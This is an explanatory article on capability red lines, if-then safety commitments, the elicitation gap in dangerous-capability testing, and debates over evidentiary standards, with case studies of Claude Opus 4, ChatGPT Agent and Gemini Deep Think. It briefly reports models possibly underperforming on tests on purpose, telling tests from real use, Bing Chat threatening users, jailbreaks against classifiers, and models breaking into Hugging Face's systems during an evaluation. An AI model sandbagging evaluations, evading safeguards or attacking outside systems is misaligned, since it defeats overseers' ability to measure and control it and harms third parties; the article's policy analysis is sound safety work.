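# Red lines for dangerous AI capabilities: why proof of danger can come too late, and how testing effort affects the trigger

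## How capability red lines work

A capability red line is a limit on AI development that depends on what a model can do. A developer or a government describes a dangerous ability in advance and agrees that if a model has it, development must stop, or continue only with stated safeguards. That level of ability is called a capability threshold, or a tripwire. Most red lines today are promises that AI companies have made about their own models. They mainly concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

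### One threshold from test to safeguard

A standard example is a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of red lines for AI, described such a threshold in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He imagines a novice with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model crosses the line if its advice would give that person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

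Nobody can directly test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, because the experiment would involve real weapons. So the company's testers begin by asking the model biology questions that are easier than the real task. If the model does worse than a person working without AI, it is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, and the company has a reason to stop testing. A good score is much less conclusive, because answering questions is very different from coaching someone through months of laboratory work.

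The testers then need something closer to the real task. They can recruit volunteers, give half of them the model, and set everyone harmless laboratory work that resembles the hard parts. The difference between the groups' results is the model's uplift, or how much better people do with it than with the tools they already had. The most demanding version of such a trial that is still safe to run is called a limit evaluation. These trials are slow and expensive. Karnofsky also describes a shortcut, in which a human expert plays the part of a future model over chat. The transcripts show where novices get stuck, and testers can write quick automated questions about those points.

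The company's tests were easier than the real task, so a pass does not show that the model has crossed the threshold. But if the company waits for certainty, it may have no safeguards ready. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, where the company acts when the results suggest that the threshold is near.

If the volunteers with the model did clearly better, the company treats the line as crossed. In Karnofsky's example, it may then release the model only in a form that would reliably keep a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. It can train the model to refuse and use a second AI system to monitor requests. These safeguards count as adequate only if a red team, hired to break them, fails. The company must also protect the model's weights (its numerical parameters) well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. Anyone with the weights can undo the refusal training,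 so a model over this line might also be barred from release with open weights. If the company cannot meet both requirements, it should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, that probably means pausing development while the model is still some way short of the threshold.

### The if-then commitment and its spread

This arrangement is called an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. The commitment also needs tests for whether a model has X, a promise to delay if Y is not ready, and someone outside the product team to check that the company complied. Part of its appeal is that people can support it without agreeing on when X will arrive. People who expect X next year can expect the safeguards soon, and anyone who doubts X will ever arrive loses little beyond the cost of testing.

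Companies define dangerous capabilities differently, and the wording affects when a red line is triggered. Anthropic's 2025 policy placed its lower weapons threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". OpenAI's threshold also concerns novices, but it compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's chatbot cannot raise the baseline. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", so it depends on consequences as well as ability. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found the same difference in the companies' cyber thresholds and pointed out that one model could cross OpenAI's "High" line without triggering Google DeepMind's. They also judged that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification.

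METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by the time Karnofsky wrote. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to monitor how close their models came to them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

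Twelve companies had published a policy of this general kind by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven commit the company to bringing out a model's full ability during testing. Companies also revise their policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, including a rewrite in February 2026. In July 2026, outside reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

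Legislators have meanwhile turned parts of the practice into law:

- California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that describes their thresholds and safeguards, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out.
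- New York's RAISE Act reached its final form in March 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.
- Illinois followed in July 2026 and added yearly independent audits, which neither of the other states requires, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.
- In the European Union, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with enforcement set to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign the accompanying code must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

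The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That figure determines which developers have duties, not when a model becomes dangerous. In California, the developer still chooses the danger threshold but must publish and comply with it. This fits the pattern described in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. The most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. Congress may go further. As of December 4, 2026, three pending bills would let the federal government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

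### What a test result proves

All of these rules depend on testing what a model can do, and the results vary with the testers' methods. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. The simplest method is prompting, in which testers reword the request, add worked examples, or break the task into steps. They can also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, along with scaffolding, which is software that feeds results back to the model so it can check its work and continue. They can allow many attempts and count the best one, or let the model reason for longer before it answers, which takes more computing time. And they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, either on similar tasks or to stop it from refusing.

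Companies that sign the EU code must use state-of-the-art elicitation. Their methods must also match what likely misusers could manage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with more or better elicitation.

Because of this gap, passing a test is much stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failing one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes test results as lower bounds. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failing score alone does not show whether the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out.

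Suppose, for illustration, that a model succeeds at a hacking task once in a thousand attempts with a plain prompt and once in twenty with good tools. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| | One attempt | Fifty attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 0.1% | 5% |
| With tools | 5% | 92% |

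A tester who tries once with a plain prompt will almost certainly record a failure. With only the tools or only the extra attempts, the chance of failure is still about 95 percent. With both, the same model usually passes. Real tests have produced similar jumps. Barnett and Thiergart cite a software-vulnerability test on which GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5 percent to 71 percent with new scaffolding, and to 100 percent with repeated attempts.

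Repeating the same kind of test does not solve the problem. If a model fails fifty times in a row with a plain prompt, testers can be 95 percent confident that its success rate with a plain prompt is below about 6 percent. But those failures do not measure its success rate with tools, which is what an attacker would care about.

The arithmetic assumes that someone can recognize the one success among the failures. This is often easy in hacking, because the attacker can see whether a break-in worked. A novice with fifty laboratory plans, only one of them sound, would find it much harder to identify the right one. Repeated attempts should therefore probably carry more weight in cyber tests than in biological ones.

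Companies often want to make an inability argument, claiming that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing even when pushed. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot establish an upper limit on ability, since nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. Taken strictly, this means no test could clear a model, and Karnofsky also concedes that full certainty will probably never come. But the standard can be lower for human misuse, because testers need only do better than the people who might misuse the model. Testers may also have advantages, such as fine-tuning access or a version without safety training. If a strong team with those advantages cannot get the model to do the dangerous thing, that is real evidence that amateurs could not either.

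Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think current testing falls short of it. The testers' advantage also largely disappears once attackers get the weights through theft or open release. The reasoning does not apply to a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, because such a model might underperform in the test on purpose.

Passing a test is also limited evidence of a dangerous capability. A model may pass because it memorized similar tasks from its training data, which is weak evidence of how it would handle a new problem. If the test uses a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, a pass proves only that the model can do the stand-in. Concluding that it can do the real task requires judging how similar the two are.

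### Ability, access and harm

Disputes about red lines often conflate three claims: that a model *can* do something dangerous, that it *does* so for ordinary users, and that harm follows in the world. Each claim needs its own evidence, and each can be true while the next is false.

To learn what a model can do, testers should remove its refusals. A model that refuses to answer may still be able to, so a company that counts refusals as failures is measuring its safeguards rather than the model's capability. The model's behavior for ordinary users depends on those safeguards, which red teams should test. A model may be well over a capability threshold and still give the public nothing dangerous. The if-then commitment aims for this outcome, so a company has not necessarily broken a promise when its model crosses a threshold.

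Harm depends on much else besides the model. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm that a successful attack does. The model's contribution is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. How the company releases the model matters too: in their framework, restricted access lowers the exposure relative to a public service, and open weights can raise it. Other defenses may hold even when the model's do not. Karnofsky notes that tight enough controls on key materials could stop a would-be attacker who has excellent advice.

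Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack and a model raises their chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent. Under the formula, the expected number of successful attacks triples, from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. Yet in roughly three years out of four, no attack would succeed. When disasters are rare, a quiet year is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless. A rule triggered only by visible harm could go a long time without taking effect, and the trigger could be a catastrophe. Calculating the risk in advance is also difficult. When Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support a number.

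### Four views on what should trigger action

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the resulting problem an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a report on California's law. If governments act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some people conclude that safeguards and halts should wait until someone has demonstrated the danger, because restrictions based on a guess have real drawbacks. Supporters of a precautionary trigger want safeguards to apply as soon as developers can no longer rule out the dangerous ability. Others would set the line earlier, using a general measure of AI progress such as effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms), so that preparations begin before tests reveal any specific danger. Others doubt that fixed lines work and would have developers judge each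 model's overall risk, taking into account its safeguards and the circumstances of its release.

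## The case for acting only on demonstrated danger

The demand for demonstrated danger took shape in 2024, during the fight over a California bill called SB 1047. The bill would have required AI companies to write and keep if-then commitments, but let them decide the content. Opponents complained that nobody had seen any of the disasters its supporters feared. That September, seventeen academics, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Dawn Song of Berkeley, proposed in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that, as a general rule, if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risk could do more harm than good.

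An order to halt a model would clearly be highly committal and a duty to report test results probably would not be, but Bommasani and colleagues do not say where the boundary lies. The boundary matters because a capability red line includes both.

Proponents of this approach want evidence of marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond existing technologies such as search engines. If a novice can already find a set of laboratory instructions online, a chatbot that recites them adds little. The measured risk depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the first model raises a novice's chance of building a weapon by one percentage point over a search engine, and each yearly release adds another point. The fifth release is then five points above the search engine, even though no release looks alarming compared with the one before it. A regulator who adopts this test therefore has to choose a fixed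 baseline in advance, or a danger that grows in small steps may never count as demonstrated.

### Why forecasts are not enough

Another of the seventeen, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, has developed the reasoning most fully with his colleague Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments cannot base restrictions on estimated odds of catastrophe. An insurer can price a car policy from records of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds because the rules and the deck are fixed. Nobody has either kind of basis for estimating the odds of an AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

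The usual cost-benefit method can't settle whether a rule is worthwhile when the estimates are that far apart. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster. It is worth having if the chance of the disaster without it is above 0.1 percent. If one forecaster puts that chance at 0.01 percent and another at 5 percent, the rule is worth having by the second estimate but not by the first. The costs are uncertain too, since a restriction might make the disaster more likely, for example by keeping good tools from defenders.

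This is a strong argument against false precision, but it is not by itself a reason to wait. A government that leaves a model alone is also relying on a guess about the odds. In the example, it is acting as if the chance were below 0.1 percent.

Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions is their view that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047 had no commercial stake in it but thought the government was overstepping its authority, because the justifications persuaded only people who already shared the bill's assumptions.

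Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that capability thresholds mark the point where danger begins. *At a glance*, a guide to their own essays, sums up one from May 2025 with the line that no capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts". Businesses have to build products around a new ability and reorganize their work before much changes. Whether an ability does harm also depends on context that the model lacks, such as whether a persuasive email it writes is for marketing or phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defenses further along the route to harm, in email filters, secure browsers and the screening of orders for biological materials.

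But slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. As the two authors acknowledged in 2026, an attacker does not have to reorganize a company before using a new tool. Their confidence about misuse depends on defenders keeping up with attackers.

They are more doubtful about catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system does enormous damage against the intentions of its developer or user. They call this risk speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that more research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But the astronomers had seven years before the possible impact, whereas AI companies keep building more capable models while researchers gather evidence. Waiting for that evidence is safe only if it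 leaves enough time to respond.

### What false alarms cost

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right, but argue that a rule responding to "anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones" needs a stronger justification. They think the justification must be stronger still if the rule burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or if the executive imposes it without the usual legislative process.

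Their best historical example is encryption. The US government feared that encryption software would help criminals hide their communications, so it imposed export controls, proposed that every product give the authorities access to encrypted data, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and commerce. Similarly, the first draft of a 1995 Senate bill, written after the Oklahoma City bombing, would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

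Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on AI either to fail or to grow. Nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, yet they have still required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match a leading model within months. To keep an ability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and then ordinary paid access as well. They argue that if a restriction gains only a few months, the urgent task is to use that time to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids.

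A month after their essay appeared, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite legal scholars who regard such presidential regulation as less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. The episode supports the worry about unilateral power. It is weaker evidence about whether the danger was real, since negotiators can lift a restriction because they fixed the problem, because there was none, or because a company pushed hard enough.

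Supporters of the high standard also point to warnings that did not come true. After examining 78 election deepfakes, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in December 2024 that political misinformation was not an AI problem. A government that acts on a mistaken warning will probably find it harder to win support for the next restriction, which may be the one that is needed. This fear is reasonable, but the record behind it is thin, and deepfakes and encryption are a poor guide to the odds of an AI-assisted epidemic. A missed danger would also damage a government's credibility, in addition to the harm it caused directly.

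Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism about cyber defense is better founded. Automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years. Software became safer because defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. They admit that the early internet was rough, when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that the AI transition will not be smooth by default either. They allow that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They also concede that the federal government has so far done little to build the defenses they recommend, which weakens their alternative because hospitals, for example, cannot rely on protections that nobody has funded.

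### Responses prepared in advance

Bommasani and colleagues called for an early-warning system that would combine laboratory tests of dangerous capabilities with reports of real misuse, to give society time to respond before a model crosses "predefined red lines". They also wanted researchers and officials to write a blueprint in advance that matches possible conditions with candidate policy responses.

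They set out four steps toward it:

1. List the kinds of risk, so that no important one is missing.
2. Study how much AI adds to each.
3. List the available policy responses.
4. Match responses to conditions.

The conditions could be demonstrated harms or "specific model capabilities", so the plan lets the government act before anyone is hurt. For example, before a laboratory trial begins, lawmakers might adopt a blueprint that requires companies to restrict access to a model and suppliers to screen their customers if novices with the model clearly outperform novices with a search engine.

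The newsletter Transformer pointed out at the time that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. It added that if lawmakers wait for a model to cross the line and then need two years to pass a law, the response may come too late. The blueprint helps only if someone has the authority to carry it out when the evidence arrives.

The 2024 call also leaves open the hardest part of the dispute, which is what capability or test score should trigger a response and what that response should be. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, find its four steps easy to agree with but too vague to use. They note that a large catalog of AI risks already existed when the call came out, and that nobody can say what would count as completing the first step. They worry that vague milestones could let opponents of regulation ask for more research indefinitely.

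### Evidence from the regulated industry

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence should guide policy, but they argue that the available evidence is biased in one direction, so policymakers who require a high standard of proof will neglect the same kinds of risk every time.

Part of the problem is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, which other developers could have learned from. Companies also have legal reasons not to disclose dangers or even write them down. Casper and colleagues quote published advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help the other side in a lawsuit.

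Financial ties to industry matter as well. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organizations by papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for a large technology company or received its funding, according to a study that Casper and colleagues cite. Casper and colleagues found that the 2024 call had five authors with undisclosed industry ties, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders. Readers should have known about these ties, though they do not make the argument wrong. When the group published again in 2025, it listed its members' affiliations.

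Some dangers are also hard to study before they happen. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, which launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are still compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 28 percent.

Their tobacco example fits less well. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and they set the remark beside recent statements about AI. But Congress already had strong evidence by then, because the US Surgeon General had concluded in a 1964 report that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. The example shows that an industry can delay regulation by asking for more proof after good proof exists, but not that governments should act before the proof arrives.

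The early research on the ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also cite, is a better precedent for that. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* acknowledges another limit to the comparison with tobacco. Some leaders of AI companies stress the dangers of their own products, which tobacco executives did not. A cynic might answer that these leaders hope to persuade regulators that only the companies can manage the risk. Either way, the companies hold much of the information, and outsiders have trouble checking it.

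The people who want a high standard of proof share this distrust. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan, Bommasani and two others pointed out in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They were questioning an exaggerated claim of success, but a regulator who had to rely on a company's finding that its model was harmless would have the same difficulty checking it.

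Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. Process regulation governs how they go about it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. They argue that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

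Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures. Among other things, developers would register their most advanced models, assess the risks, admit independent assessors and report serious incidents. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine, and the United States only one, a government AI institute. The American state laws that followed also mostly regulate process. Critics say that paperwork of this kind leads to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded people. That is a fair answer in principle, though a company might still doubt that officials will read its disclosures carefully.

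The two sides now largely agree on process rules. In July 2025, all seventeen people who wrote the 2024 call, with three new colleagues, acknowledged that appeals to evidence had sometimes been used to justify inaction. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, track harm after release, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. That protection matters because researchers who test a model's defenses by breaking them usually violate the company's terms of service. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements and whistleblower protection, which they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be.

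### The evidence dilemma

Even with more information, decision-makers must still decide before all the evidence is in. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this evidence dilemma arises because AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. The report describes the choice between acting early and waiting but does not recommend a policy. Its writing team included Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor, and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so people on both sides of the argument helped produce it.

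Policymakers who wait for conclusive evidence will tend to wait longest on the risks that researchers understand least. Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence on harm from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but for dangers that depend on future abilities, researchers have to rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world. Models now also distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

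In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, as Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* recounts. The incident demonstrated that AI models can get around their developers' safeguards and attack an outside company. It happened before most governments had a response ready, and it does not show whether the same models could help a novice make a biological weapon.

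In 2025, several AI companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the danger was real, but the companies added safeguards and released the models. Under a high standard of proof, a government would arguably have had no grounds to require those safeguards. A government that accepted inconclusive tests as enough could have required the safeguards and left the companies to produce evidence that the models were safe.

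## The case for acting when danger can no longer be ruled out

A precautionary trigger puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must apply stronger safeguards unless it can show that its model lacks the dangerous capability. Supporters would rather require some unnecessary safeguards, which a company can remove later, than miss one that would have prevented an irreversible harm such as an epidemic.

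Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) turned this idea into a procedure. A new model needed full testing if its effective compute had grown by a factor of four since the last full round, or if six months' worth of improvements in elicitation methods had accumulated. Testers had to argue that they had considered the likely routes to harm and that the model lacked the necessary skills. They also had to show that people with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful help from a version without safety training, and to forecast how far the results might improve before the next round. If the case was not strong enough, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would add the next level of safeguards and check whether the model also needed the level above that.

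Anthropic expected this to produce long periods of uncertainty. It warned in a footnote that for "a substantial period" models might not be demonstrably close to a threshold, yet the company might still be unable to rule out that they had reached it.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had never activated before. They apply at the company's lower weapons threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical training. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing before it had the test results. Its previous top model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold not to need these safeguards, but it had improved on tasks that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic therefore decided to apply them to its next leading model even if it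 had not established that they were necessary.

In the most realistic test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders at the consulting firm Deloitte gave the internet group an average score of 25 percent and the group with Opus 4 an average of 63 percent, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk.

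Opus 4 was therefore narrowly on the safe side. Anthropic still decided the result was too close to rule out the danger, and the arithmetic supports that decision. If the internet group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have been almost 2.9. Anthropic reports a margin of error of 13 points on each average, so a difference of three points could easily be chance.

The trial could fail to clear a model, but with the internet group at 25 percent, it could not have proved danger by the upper bar, Anthropic's own standard for significant risk, however good the model was. Even a group that wrote perfect plans would have reached an uplift of only 4, assuming that the scale stops at 100 percent. Anthropic's alternative bar, a raw uplift of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points.

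The other biology tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long virology tasks, five attempts each | Below 50% is reassuring, above 80% is not | 83% on one task, 72% on the other |
| Virology questions with images | The expert average, 22.1% | Above the bar, like every other model in the comparison |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
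| Designing viral DNA that evades screening | A working design that evades several screening methods | Working designs or evasion, never both |

The virology tasks gave the most reason for concern. On the weapons questions, though, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, and every participant in the planning trial made critical mistakes. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model over three days, found substantially higher risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic admitted that it did not know how uplift in a written exercise carries over to the real world, or how much hands-on laboratory skill matters. It had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, and said it might remove them if further testing cleared the model.

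The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. They target universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defenses. An attacker would need one because a weapons project takes many exchanges with the model. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report such jailbreaks, and it exempts some vetted users with legitimate needs. To protect the model's weights, it uses more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access and a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic described the extra computing power the classifiers need as moderate and conceded that they would sometimes block harmless questions.

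### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI followed on July 17, 2025, with ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks on a computer. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*. In biology, that level is for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), released with the model, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

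No single test score explains the decision. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the agent did no better than earlier models, but even the much older GPT-4o had scored above the human average of 40 percent. On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, the agent beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert but did not beat the experts' consensus. On open-ended questions about how to fix a faulty laboratory procedure, it scored below the median expert.

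The agent improved most clearly at searching the literature. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, picked ten extremely hard questions whose answers lay in obscure or scattered publications. The agent got four right, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI also had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it might compress days of research into minutes, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

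OpenAI's main argument was that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold, and that a series of small gains could carry a model across it without any one of them looking important. Judging the gains together avoids the problem of a shifting baseline.

It also makes the timing of the High designation hard to explain. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, found that the agent performed similarly to o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. If o3 was close to the threshold, a strict rule of treating models as High unless danger could be ruled out would probably have applied to it too. OpenAI had been working on its biological safeguards for more than a year, so it may have made the designation when they were ready. This explanation fits the dates but is only a guess.

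OpenAI paired the designation with a two-stage filter on all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model determines whether the user may see the answer. On a deliberately difficult test set, the slower model caught 84 percent of the dangerous material, and about 35 percent of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with biological weapons and may report extreme cases to the police. Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched them.

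One of OpenAI's results is only weak evidence against the designation, because participants used a version of the product with protections in place, which meant the test measured the safeguards more than the underlying ability. People without a biology background took quizzes on producing anthrax and abrin, a plant toxin, with and without the agent. Their average score on anthrax was 37.8 percent without the agent and 36.9 percent with it. On abrin, the average was 44.7 percent without it and 50.5 percent with it.

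OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary treatment the following month, again without definitive evidence.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below them. An alert means that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Because the alert is partly a forecast, it can be correct even if the current model is safe.

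In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model beat its predecessors on every multiple-choice benchmark in this area, but the assessment relied more on expert judgment. Eight specialists from inside the company and seven from outside worked through attack scenarios, then estimated how much the model would improve a poorly equipped attacker's chances compared with web searches. They saw substantial uplift in some stages, although the model did not consistently get a user through all the hardest steps.

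Google DeepMind said it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level. It released the model with filters against dangerous answers, automated monitoring backed by human reviewers, and penalties for abusive accounts.

Three months later, the company withdrew the warning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold, though Google DeepMind kept protections in place. This counts in favor of precautionary triggers, because the company acted under uncertainty, kept investigating and reached an answer.

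But Google DeepMind also rewrote the threshold between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. The earlier version asked whether a model could substantially increase a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one asked whether the model's help would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on some laboratory questions, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of its all-clear came from new evidence and how much from the new wording.

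### How tests stop being reassuring

These decisions came after models had saturated the easy tests, meaning they scored so high that the tests no longer distinguished between them. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions released in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model had scored 75 percent at fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79 percent scored by human experts with internet access. Anthropic considered its image-based virology test saturated when it released Opus 4, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. The later Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on that test, more than twice the expert average, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's results.

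A saturated test does not show that a model is dangerous. Imagine 100 models, of which ten are dangerous, and a biology quiz that every dangerous model passes. If 18 of the 90 harmless models also pass, the quiz rules out danger for the other 72. As models get better at biology in general, perhaps 81 of the harmless ones pass, and the quiz rules out danger for only nine. A company with no better test would then have to put safeguards on 91 models to cover the ten that need them.

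The most serious objection to a precautionary trigger is that it applies when testers don't know whether a model is dangerous, as well as when the model is dangerous. Their uncertainty may only mean that they have run out of hard questions.

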